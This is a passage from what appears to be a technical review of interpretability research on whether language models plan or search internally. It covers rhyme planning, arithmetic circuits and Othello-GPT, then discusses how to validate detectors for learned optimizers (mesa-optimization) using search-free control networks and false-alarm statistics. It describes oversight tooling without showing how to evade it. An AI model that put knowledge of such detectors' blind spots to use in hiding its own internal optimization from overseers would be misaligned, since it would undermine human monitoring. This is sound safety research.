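The circuits behind such rhymes show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Towards its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active and cause attention heads to copy rhyme features from the end of the first line, such as those for the sound of "stayed". Strengthening the end-of-line features early in the second line made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Weakening them reduced exact rhymes to below 20% on couplets that the models had previously completed correctly.

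The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. In the larger models, the second line followed the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which the researchers count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without this steering, then had the steered model finish both. If steering had changed the earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered wording than after the original, but it did so equally often after both.

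Steering changed the wording in the 8B and 14B models more than random sampling would. This change is not enough to show backward planning, because the new words may not make the planned rhyme easier to reach. The test may also have missed a small effect, since the steering was already pushing the model towards the new rhyme in both cases.

The 14B model sometimes seems to plan a short phrase. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while the model was continuing children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase such as "a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the continuations contained the intended word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

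### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui tested separately whether rhyme information is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. They call a position's activations a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme word from them substantially better than from activations at other positions. The position is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations also redirects the rhyme. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

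Each model was given only the first lines of 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and wrote its own second lines. Linear probes were trained on 1,000 of these completions to predict the model's rhyme word from its activations, and tested on the other 200. The rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

In the largest model of each family, probes for a coming word did much worse at the words of the second line than at the line break. If information about the coming word simply built up as the model approached it, they should have done better at the words of the second line. The advantage of the line break over the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B, where 1 is perfect accuracy. For the Qwen3 and Llama models up to 8B, the advantage was not clearly different from zero.

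As a check, Ma and Rui trained probes on the models' continuations of 1,200 ordinary passages. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens, the probes did no better at any layer of the three models than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The couplet probes therefore do not succeed merely because language models always represent words that far ahead.

The check does not show that the model has chosen its rhyme by the line break. Ordinary text rarely restricts a word eight tokens ahead as much as a rhyme does. If an attention head copied "fright" to the line break, a probe could learn that "night" and "light" often follow, even if the model never used the copy. Ma and Rui mention this possibility, which is why they turned to patching.

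Hanna and Ameisen also found, outside poetry, that activations can predict a later word but have little effect on whether the model writes it. They had models continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a second animal, the model wrote the second animal in less than 10% of cases.

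### Patching the line break

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They patched one position's activation from the line with "fear" into the line with "fright" and measured how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

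They drew 20 samples per pair and condition. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models had a line-break rate above 7%. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore rhyme using the last word of the first line rather than the rhyme information that can be read from them at the line break.

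When Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, was patched one layer at a time, patches in early layers were highly effective at the last word but not at the line break. Around layer 30, this reversed. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines followed the new rhyme.

A patch can affect only what the model computes afterwards, which explains the reversal. Before the handoff, the line break has not yet received the rhyme, so replacing "fright" with "fear" at the last word also changes the rhyme the line break will receive. After the handoff, the line break has its own copy, and the words of the second line mostly get the rhyme from that copy, so changing the last word has little effect.

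The 95% interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. It is wide because Ma and Rui treated the five pairs, not the 100 samples, as the independent cases, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Even so, its lower limit is well above the upper limit for every other model, which was at most 21%. Ma and Rui also repeated the test with steering vectors estimated from 1,000 lines. Steering Gemma 3 27B at the line break then succeeded in 85–95% of cases between layers 30 and 40, while steering still had no effect on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

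These experiments show less than those on Haiku. The prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui checked only the final rhyme. They did not test whether the stored rhyme shapes the words before it. They also counted any word with the right sound as a success, so a stored sound would explain the result just as well as a planned word would.

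Maar and colleagues provide some evidence that models plan a specific word. At the line break, they tried to steer models between "light" and "night". Because these words rhyme, the sound alone could not explain a change. On the one prompt they describe, steering shifted the probability of the chosen word by up to 50 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering between rhyme families had a stronger effect in both models, so the line break probably contains more information about the sound than about the exact word.

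### Five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B

To find what carries rhyme information to the line break, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99.

Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Replacing the whole activation at the best layer changed it in 63%, so the five heads account for about three-quarters of that effect. Since no head was enough alone, the heads probably carry overlapping or complementary parts of the rhyme.

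Patching a head's output also replaces anything it read from other positions. To isolate the route from the last word, Ma and Rui first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again and inserted only these recorded outputs. With the same five heads, 57% of the lines followed the new rhyme, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching randomly chosen heads, heads that attend to the comma, or the MLP layers at the line break had no effect.

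The 90% figure is imprecise, because its interval extends beyond 100%. Adding more heads made the intervention less effective, and the figure fell to 32% with fifteen heads. The five heads are clearly an important route, but there were too few prompts to tell whether the model uses the same heads for every rhyme.

Gemma 3 27B can get the rhyme from either the line break or the last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to just one of them, the model still rhymed and planned well. Its performance collapsed only when they blocked both. The model seems to use the copy of the rhyme information at the line break when it is available, and the last word otherwise.

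In Gemma 2 9B, they found two heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. Across four couplets, patching these heads reproduced 59–93% of the effect that steering at the line break had on the model's preference between two continuations. The heads attend to both the last word and the line break, and they affect the output mainly near the end of the line. A model can therefore have a copy of the rhyme at the line break and still use a mechanism that acts late, like the one in Qwen3.

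### Why the conclusions differ

The four groups tested different positions and required different changes before they spoke of planning:

| Study | Where they intervened | What had to change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier position | The exact word and some words before it | Gemma 2 2B improvised the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break | The rhyme family, and wording that leads to it more often than chance | All 23 models plan |
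| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The rhyme, and wording that suits it better than the original wording | Qwen3 plans couplets forward, but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break separately | The rhyme | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |

Maar and colleagues base their claim that planning is universal on steering at the last word. Ma and Rui also found that patching at the last word works in nearly all models, but they do not take this as evidence of a plan at the line break. The two groups agree about the line break in every model they both tested.

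The two studies disagree more substantially about backward planning in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues found that the wording of its second lines favours the rhyme even without the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen found that steered wording did not favour the new rhyme. Both results could occur if the wording favours the rhyme only weakly. Maar and colleagues tested for any improvement over chance, and because they removed the first line, the wording was the only clue to the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering also supplied information about the rhyme, so the wording could add less.

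A model that looks back for its rhyme can still fit some of the line's wording to that rhyme. If it retrieves the sound of "stayed" three words before the end of the line, it can choose those three words to lead to a rhyme. This would count as backward planning under Maar and colleagues' definition, but the plan would span far fewer words than if the model chose "rabbit" before writing the line.

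### What model size predicts

Within a family, larger models generally rhyme better, and probes can predict the coming rhyme more accurately from their activations at the line break. Larger Qwen3 models are also better at choosing "an" or "is" to fit a word that comes later. Size is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model represents about later words and whether it can make short plans.

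Probe accuracy grows steadily with model size, but it is a poor guide to whether a model uses a plan at the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, but Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Within the Gemma 3 family, line-break planning is absent at 12B and strong at 27B, with no gradual increase at the smaller sizes. Extrapolating from probe accuracy would have led a researcher to wrongly expect line-break planning in Llama 3.1 70B.

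Very small models seem not to plan rhymes at all. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the line break's activations at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When he injected a word's features at the line break, the models wrote that word at the start of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. In Haiku, by contrast, an injected "green" appeared at the end of the line. Jacopin regards his result as limiting where the Haiku finding applies, not refuting it.

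Tokenization alone doesn't explain why only Gemma models use the line break. Gemma 3 has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, whereas Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one, but Gemma 3 12B shows no effect even though it has the same tokenizer as the 27B model. Ma and Rui don't know which feature of the architecture or training makes the difference, and two models from one company are too few to tell.

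## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers disagreed about rhyme planning in open-weight models largely because they intervened at different positions and set different criteria. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem, because each group chose its own unit of analysis and measure of success.

| Task | Model | Unit of analysis | Reported mechanism | Strongest causal evidence | Left unexplained |
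|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with four operators | Llama 3 8B | MLP neurons | Range, remainder and digit rules whose effects add up | Removing neurons that match a prompt's rules lowers accuracy far more than removing others | 4% of performance; 9% of the top neurons fit no rule |
| Addition | GPT-J | Shape of the number representations | Rotation on circles with several periods | A fitted helix, patched in for a number, has 86% of the effect of the real activation | About 25% of performance when fitted inputs replace the top neurons' real ones |
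| 36 + 59 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features | An estimate of the sum, combined with a table of last digits | Swapping the digit-pair features changes a predicted year from 1995 to 1998 | Not measured |
| Legal moves in Othello | Othello-GPT | Probe directions and neurons | A record of the board and many local rules | Editing the record cuts errors about the altered board from 2.68 to 0.12 | Short rules fit 55% of layer-5 neurons poorly |
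| Two-step questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features | A chain through the intermediate answer, alongside a stored link | Replacing Texas with California changes Austin to Sacramento | How much each route contributes |
| Rhyming couplets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features | Planned words at the line break shape the next line | An injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | About half of the poems show no planned word |
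| Rhyming couplets | Gemma 3 27B and 13 other open models | Activations at one position | Most models rely on the last word of the first line; Gemma 3 27B copies the rhyme to the line break | Patching the line break changes 67% of rhymes in Gemma 3 27B and at most 7% in the others | A third of Gemma 3 27B's rhymes; whether the copy shapes earlier words |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The 4% for Llama 3 8B is a share of the model's performance, the 55% for Othello-GPT is a share of the neurons in one layer, and the half for Haiku's couplets is a share of poems.

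### Many contributions and several routes

In all seven cases, many components contribute to the output in parallel. This alone is weak evidence of whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm, because the residual stream makes such contributions easy to combine.

Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, and distinguish contributions that work only together from contributions that can replace one another. Haiku needs both the estimate and the last digit to get 95. But either the chain through Texas or the stored link from Dallas might be enough to produce "Austin". Similarly, Gemma 3 27B can find a rhyme using either the line break or the last word of the first line.

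The difference affects what researchers can learn from an ablation, because removing a part that others can replace may change little. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. When researchers suppress one of these heads, heads in later layers compensate.

Whole circuits may also be interchangeable. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others masked. Chen's team penalised the reuse of connections and found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could do without any one of them. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that an ability need not depend on a single privileged mechanism. However, the experiment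 may overstate how many mechanisms the intact model uses, because a circuit that is sufficient when everything else is masked may normally contribute very little.

The networks also reuse parts across tasks. Llama 3.1 8B adds months with neurons that it also uses for ordinary addition, and Haiku's features for 6 + 9 help it predict the year of a citation. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

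Reuse has limits. In Llama 3 8B, almost half of the important neurons for each operator serve only that operator. Queloz and Beckmann also describe a test in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, and could say that "out" and "soft" do not. But it did not apply this knowledge when it had to complete such a poem, and ended the third line in "soft" to go with "out".

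### What fits into one forward pass

A forward pass is one run through a model's layers, and it produces one token. An answer such as "95" or "Austin" must come from a single pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. Addition fits easily within this limit if the model combines many partial results at once. To answer a two-step question, the model must find the first answer early enough for later layers to use it. Updating an Othello board move by move does not fit within the limit, which may be why Othello-GPT uses parallel rules.

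Haiku writes the second line of a couplet over several forward passes, so it can store a rhyme in one pass and use it in later ones. This is why researchers ask whether Haiku plans when it writes a couplet, but not when it adds 36 + 59. But features for "rabbit" are already active at the line break. If Haiku searches for its rhyme, it has to finish by then, in the layers below those features.

Written reasoning loosens this limit, because a model can propose an answer in one sentence and check it in the next. Queloz and Beckmann report that Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written steps consist of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model, which had no reasoning training, already contained activation patterns for these moves. Using a simple classifier to choose each move and steer the base model towards it closed most of the performance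 gap between the two models. A model could therefore carry out a search in the text it writes, even if no single forward pass contains one. The seven cases do not test this, because the models answered without written reasoning.

### Differences by size

Model size seems to matter for planning. Hanna and Ameisen found this for the choice of "an" in Qwen3, and Ma and Rui found it for the line break in Gemma 3.

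Arithmetic shows no similar change from rules to procedures. Nikankin and colleagues repeated their removal experiment on Llama 3 70B, and removing neurons that matched a prompt's rules again lowered accuracy more than removing other neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models of different sizes learn different algorithms for addition, but their three models all had six to eight billion parameters.

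Queloz and Beckmann collect several reasons to expect larger networks to generalise better. Extra width gives training more ways out of poor solutions, and simpler solutions take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings. Spare capacity also lets a model learn rare tasks that a smaller one would not. These arguments suggest that general procedures are more likely in large models, but they do not show that a given model relies on one. The seven cases cannot show it either, because the task and the method change along with the size.

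### How the method affects the finding

The effect of method is clearest in GPT-J, where Nikankin and colleagues reported a bag of heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark reported the Clock algorithm. Both groups studied the same network, so much of the difference probably comes from their methods.

Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons one at a time to find when each fires and which numbers it supports, so any result would take the form of an if-then rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a single curve that fits the representations of all the numbers. A successful fit gives a formula that covers every input, with any deviation counted as error. At some layers, their nine-component helix for the sum reproduced the effect of GPT-J's final position better than 27 principal components did. This is good evidence for the formula, but the same method would overlook a neuron that responds only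 to multiples of 13.

Both descriptions can be partly true of the same neurons, as the idealized example of a neuron for sums ending in 8 showed. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that Fourier features play a role, but regard them as one part of a mechanism with many other features and rules.

Probes test for information that the researcher chose in advance, so they tend to find representations, such as the Othello board. Attribution graphs trace influences within the model on a single prompt, so they tend to find paths, and researchers then have to guess the general rule behind them. These methods are not designed to detect search, so the lack of reported search in these studies is weaker evidence against it than a failed attempt to find it would be.

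Researchers could compare the two accounts of GPT-J by using them to predict its errors. Rules and rotation can both explain why its wrong answers are usually off by ten, but working copies of the two mechanisms would probably fail on different sums. The account whose copy better predicts which sums GPT-J gets wrong would have stronger support.

### Four conditions for search

By definition, search requires several candidates, an objective that scores them, and selection by score. These three conditions imply a fourth, that changing the objective should change the candidates or which one is selected.

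The network must represent the objective internally, because otherwise any system would pass the test. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can describe even a brick as maximising an objective that gives 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. They cite TreeQN, an agent trained by reward, as a clear example of a network that does search. TreeQN plans through a tree of possible future states to help work out how valuable each action is, although its designers built this search in.

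The next table applies the conditions to the seven cases. It leaves out the final scoring of tokens.

| Case | Several candidates | Objective that scores them | Selection by score | Response to a different objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B | Overlapping sets of numbers | None found | None found | No objective to change |
| Periodic addition | None found | None found | None found | No objective to change |
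| 36 + 59 in Haiku | A range and a last digit, but no complete answers to compare | None found | None found | No objective to change |
| Othello-GPT | Many legal moves | Legality, but only through separate rules for each move | None; legal moves get similar probabilities | Editing the board changes the moves, but the board is the situation, not an objective |
| Two-step questions in Haiku | None found | None found | None found | Replacing Texas changes the answer, but Texas is an intermediate step |
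| Couplets in Haiku | "Rabbit" and "habit" | Possibly rhyme and topic | Unclear | Unclear; the main experiments changed the word, not the rhyme |
| Couplets in open models | Not shown | Possibly the rhyme sound | Not shown | A new rhyme sound leads to a new rhyme |

The open models respond to a new rhyme sound, but so would a rhyming dictionary, and a pocket calculator gives a different answer when someone replaces 36 with 37. Meeting the fourth condition is therefore not enough to establish a search, although failing it can rule one out.

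### Whether "rabbit" and "habit" are a small search

Haiku's carrot couplet is the hardest case, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. This can be described as a small search in which the rhyme features set a requirement and both words meet it. "Rabbit" also suits a line about a carrot, which would explain why the model chooses it and then writes a line that leads to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, as a search would if its best option became unavailable. On this reading, the strength of a word's features is its score. The definition doesn't require many candidates or a loop that tries them in turn.

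The same findings fit associative recall followed by conditioning. The sound of "grab it" activates words with a similar ending, much as Dallas activates Texas, and "carrot" adds to the activation of "rabbit". The words of the second line then depend on whatever is active at the line break. On this account, "rabbit" is the most active word because it has the strongest associations, and no step evaluates it as an ending. The change to "habit" also fits this account, because removing the stronger of two active words leaves the other.

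Haiku also holds competing alternatives when it has no line to plan. Queloz and Beckmann describe a prompt about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, in which the model has to name one more symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and features for disorders of the biliary system were both active. The model suggested visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia. When researchers inhibited the preeclampsia feature, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits a biliary disorder. Switching to an alternative when the leading option is inhibited is therefore not specific to planning, although someone who calls the couplet a search could also call the diagnosis a search.

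Injecting "green" does not show which account is right. The result suggests that Haiku does not check its plan after the line break, but if the model scores the candidates in earlier layers, an injected plan could bypass the scoring.

A better test would check whether the network evaluates candidates it did not recall itself. Researchers could inject "rabbit" and "green" together at the line break, below the layers where planned words normally appear, and vary the strength of each. If the network only recalls words, the word injected more strongly should usually remain stronger, with some advantage for the word the rhyme already favours. If it scores them, "rabbit" should be stronger in later layers even when "green" starts much stronger. Replacing the rhyme features with those for "seen", while keeping the injections unchanged, should then reverse the ranking. The researchers would also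 need to repeat the injections in prose, because some components cancel signals in the residual stream for reasons unrelated to rhyme.

Without such an experiment, recall is the simpler explanation, since it needs only the kind of link that leads from Dallas to Texas. Even if the test supported search, the search would cover only a few words and help write a single line. Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimizers that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

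### The heuristics hypothesis

According to the heuristics hypothesis, simple rules such as logical conditions, small calculations and lookups are enough to explain everything a neural network does. On this view, a network generalises when it combines its rules in ways that did not occur in training.

The hypothesis is compatible with planning and search. Its author expects that when a network searches, it does so using heuristics. In the couplet, for example, one heuristic could propose words with the right sound, and another could favour those that suit the topic.

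This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are an example. GPT-4 is unusually good at decoding a shift of 13, by far the most common one, which suggests that it learned special rules for that shift. On other shifts, it tends to do better when the shift is small, which suggests a noisy procedure that repeats a small step. But a rule that moves a letter by one place would produce the same pattern if the model could apply it only a few times in a row.

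A critic of the hypothesis objects that logic gates are simple too, but a computer made of them is almost impossible to interpret. To make predictions, the hypothesis needs limits on how heuristics combine. One limit the critic suggests is that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones. Haiku's feature for sums ending in 5 would break this limit if it draws on all ten pairs of last digits. A looser limit might hold, but supporters of the hypothesis would have to choose it before looking at the network.

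### Understanding from many mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann start from similar findings but argue that many crude mechanisms can amount to understanding. On their account, a model understands a task if its output comes from what they call sound circuitry. The circuitry's internal states must correspond to the parts of the problem that matter, and its steps must use this correspondence to reach correct answers reliably over a stated range of cases. The model must also activate this circuitry and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output.

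Finding a heuristic inside a network therefore does not show that the network lacks understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". Haiku, for example, combines a rough estimate of a sum, "near 92", with other results to get 95, although the estimate alone would be a poor way to add.

Wrong answers can also mislead, because a model may have a sound mechanism that other mechanisms outweigh. Queloz and Beckmann cite research on a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid. Mechanisms that respond to the argument's content interfere with this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetations. In tests on balancing parentheses, amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Right answers can also come from a shortcut. GPT-2 learned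 to classify film reviews reliably, but it relied on actors' names, and changing the name often reversed its classification.

In an earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz distinguished three levels of understanding. At the first, a model forms a concept, such as Texas. At the second, it connects concepts into facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas. At the third, it finds a principle that unifies many facts, such as a general method of addition.

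The account is only as strong as the evidence that a circuit is sound. Soundness is a matter of degree and applies to a stated range, so a large enough bag of heuristics could count as sound for sums below 100. Queloz and Beckmann also describe the 28 shared addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as a general and reliable algorithm. This goes beyond the evidence, because researchers have tested these neurons only with the rest of the model in place. The same doubt applies to the two paths in Haiku.

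Supporters of the heuristics hypothesis could accept most of these mechanisms, so the dispute is largely about whether to describe a network by its parts or by what those parts achieve together. Neither view settles whether a network searches, because Haiku could understand addition in Queloz and Beckmann's sense without comparing any candidates, and a network made entirely of heuristics could compare many.

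## Whether these networks can serve as negative controls for optimizer detectors

To measure how often an optimizer detector raises false alarms, researchers need capable networks that do not search. Several networks in the seven cases look suitable, but nobody studied them for this purpose, and researchers know more about what these networks do than about whether they also search.

### What a control has to provide

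The label "search-free" needs evidence that is independent of the detector. Attribution graphs, for example, leave out how a model computes its attention patterns. If researchers used these graphs both to label a network and to build the detector, both would miss a comparison of candidates inside the attention computation, and the detector would agree with a wrong label. If researchers instead relabeled a network as searching each time the detector flagged it, no detector could ever show a false positive.

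Controls also have to resemble the networks in which people hope to find search. If all the searching networks were large and skilled and all the controls were small and weak, a detector that only measured size or skill would separate them perfectly. In an ideal pair, both networks would have the same architecture, training data and accuracy, but only one would search.

The test needs many independent controls, because a few negative results give a poor estimate of a detector's false-positive rate. It also needs networks that do search, since a detector that never responds would pass every negative control. TreeQN could be one of these positive cases, because its architecture includes a search through future states.

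### How the seven cases measure up

| Case | Evidence that it does not search | Size and performance | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B | Most of the important neurons follow simple rules, but nobody tested for a checking step | 8 billion parameters; 84–97% right | Good, especially for addition |
| Periodic addition in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B | The model represents the sum before it scores answers, but part of the addition is unexplained | 6 to 8 billion parameters; 80.5% and 98% right | Good, but overlaps with the first case |
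| 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Both known paths run forward from the numbers | Commercial model; all sums right | Good, but the weights are not public |
| Legal moves in Othello-GPT | Looking ahead would not improve its predictions | 25 million parameters; almost no illegal moves | Good label, but a small network |
| Two-step questions in Haiku | The known routes are a chain of facts and a stored link | Commercial model | Fair, but the weights are not public |
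| Couplets in Haiku | Disputed, because two candidate words are active together | Commercial model | Unsuitable for now |
| Couplets in open models | Nobody has tested for search | Up to 70 billion parameters | Suitable for testing planning, not search |

Othello-GPT has the safest label because the argument for it comes mainly from the task, in which looking ahead does not help. This argument would hold even if every interpretability method had missed something, but it does not cover the version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games.

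A similar but weaker argument applies to addition. To check whether 85 is the sum of 47 and 38, a network would have to subtract 38 from 85, which is about as hard as adding 38 to 47, so trying out candidates would waste computation. Division is different because multiplying a candidate by the divisor may be easier than dividing, and people do long division partly by trial. Llama 3 8B's additions are therefore probably a safer control than its divisions, even though Nikankin and colleagues found the same types of rule in both.

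Only Anthropic can run a detector on Haiku's internals. Other researchers have two or three usable controls, depending on whether the two overlapping cases of arithmetic in open models are counted separately.

### How many controls a test needs

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it stays silent on *n* independent controls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

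*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a detector raises no alarms on 60 controls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 4.9%. With three controls, the bound is 63%, which is too loose to be useful. To get it below 1%, researchers would need 299 controls without an alarm.

A good detector may also raise false alarms on the controls. If its true false-alarm rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of raising none across all 60. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how many alarms they will accept. A single alarm in 60 raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to about 7.7%.

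Sixty prompts to one model provide fewer than 60 independent controls because they all run through the same weights. A peculiarity of Llama 3 8B that triggers a detector may do so on every prompt, while none of the 60 prompts can reveal false alarms caused by a peculiarity the model lacks. Suppose that half of the variation in a detector's alarms comes from differences between models, so that the correlation ρ between alarms on two prompts to the same model is 0.5. The 60 prompts then count as about two controls by the usual formula for clustered samples, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). They can still give a useful bound on the false-alarm rate for similar prompts to that model, but the bound wouldn't apply to other models.

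Ma and Rui had the same problem with their 100 samples from five pairs of prompts. When they patched all layers of Gemma 3 27B at the line break, they treated the samples as independent and got a 95% interval of 57% to 75%. For the best single layer, they treated the pairs as independent instead and got a much wider interval, 48% to 78%. The two interventions differ slightly, but most of the extra width probably comes from treating the pairs, rather than the samples, as independent.

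Training 60 copies of Othello-GPT from different random starting points would come closer to providing 60 controls. The copies might learn different procedures, as small networks do for modular addition, so someone would have to check the mechanism of each one. Even then, the bound would apply only to networks trained on legal Othello moves, and a detector could behave differently on a language model.

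### When some of the controls do search

Because nobody can yet prove that a natural network does not search, some of the labels may be wrong. Suppose that researchers have 1,000 controls and that 100 of them do search. Their detector has a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it raises an alarm on 80% of networks that search, and a true false-alarm rate of 2%. It will raise 18 alarms on the 900 networks that really are search-free and 80 on the others:

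0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098.

The researchers would see a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, almost five times the true rate, although 80 of the 98 alarms were correct.

They might then raise the detector's threshold until alarms on the controls fell to 2%. This would mostly remove correct alarms. The hidden searching networks alone contribute 0.1 × *s* to the alarm rate, where *s* is the sensitivity. Even with no false alarms, a total rate of 2% would require a sensitivity of 20% or less. The detector would therefore lose at least three-quarters of its original sensitivity, if the hidden searching networks are typical of networks that search. Training a detector on the wrong labels would have a similar effect, because it would learn to treat some signs of search as normal.

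In principle, researchers can correct for wrong labels. If *A* is the observed alarm rate and π the share of controls that search, the true false-alarm rate is

*f* = (*A* − π*s*) / (1 − π).

With *A* = 9.8% and *s* = 80%, assuming that 10% of the labels are wrong gives the right answer, 2%. Assuming 5% gives 6.1%, and assuming 12% gives 0.2%. Without a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, the correction can make the same detector look excellent or mediocre.

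A better response to an alarm is to study the network again. Researchers should also re-examine some of the controls that raised no alarm, without knowing which controls did. If they re-examined only the controls that raised alarms, they would correct only the labels that count against the detector, and any searching networks it had missed would stay on the list of controls.

### How the label changed for a chess network

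Chess networks show that wrong labels are a practical problem. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and others trained a transformer to play chess using its own predictions, without the program that conventionally tries out moves and evaluates the resulting positions. "Without search" refers only to the absence of that program, so the network may still search within its layers.

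Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, normally combines a neural network with search. Its policy network, the part that proposes moves, can also play by itself in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, June 2024) showed that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. At the start of that year, a researcher could reasonably have listed the policy network as a search-free control.

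They selected tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that were hard to solve without considering later moves. They then patched activations one square at a time. Patching the destination squares of later moves in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Zeroing a single attention weight that moves information between such squares also changed the odds of the correct move much more than such a small intervention normally would.

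This is good evidence of look-ahead, which is a kind of planning, but it does not show search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. The network meets the definition of search if it also scores these sequences and selects by score. Considering several sequences is not enough, since Haiku also has both "rabbit" and "habit" active without any known step that compares them.

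Cruz also found that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly with the position. The original experiment used puzzles chosen to favour look-ahead, and in an ordinary position the network may rely on simple rules. A single label for "Leela playing chess" would therefore still be too broad.

The network's answers also don't reliably show when it looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move loses out to another by the end of the network. The paper argues that the look-ahead still worked on these puzzles, but learned preferences overrode it. If so, a researcher who treated every failed puzzle as a case without planning would mislabel some of them.

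None of this shows that the network of Ruoss and others looks ahead, because that network is a different one with different training. But answering in one pass is no longer a good reason to assume that a chess network does not look ahead. Researchers who use natural controls should record the date and the evidence for each label, so that they can recalculate a detector's false-alarm rate when a label changes.

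### Optimization inside a prompt

A label can also be right for a network on one task and wrong on another. The main reason to expect this in language models is in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) argue that transformers can learn to run an optimization procedure on the prompt to do this.

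They trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. In the simplest task, each item *s* is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives the next item, apart from some noise. Every sequence has a new random *W*, so a network can't succeed by memorizing the matrices. It has to infer each one from the items it has already seen. The researchers' hypothesis was that the network represents an estimate Φ of the matrix and improves it by reducing the squared error on those items,

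*L*(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₜ‖².

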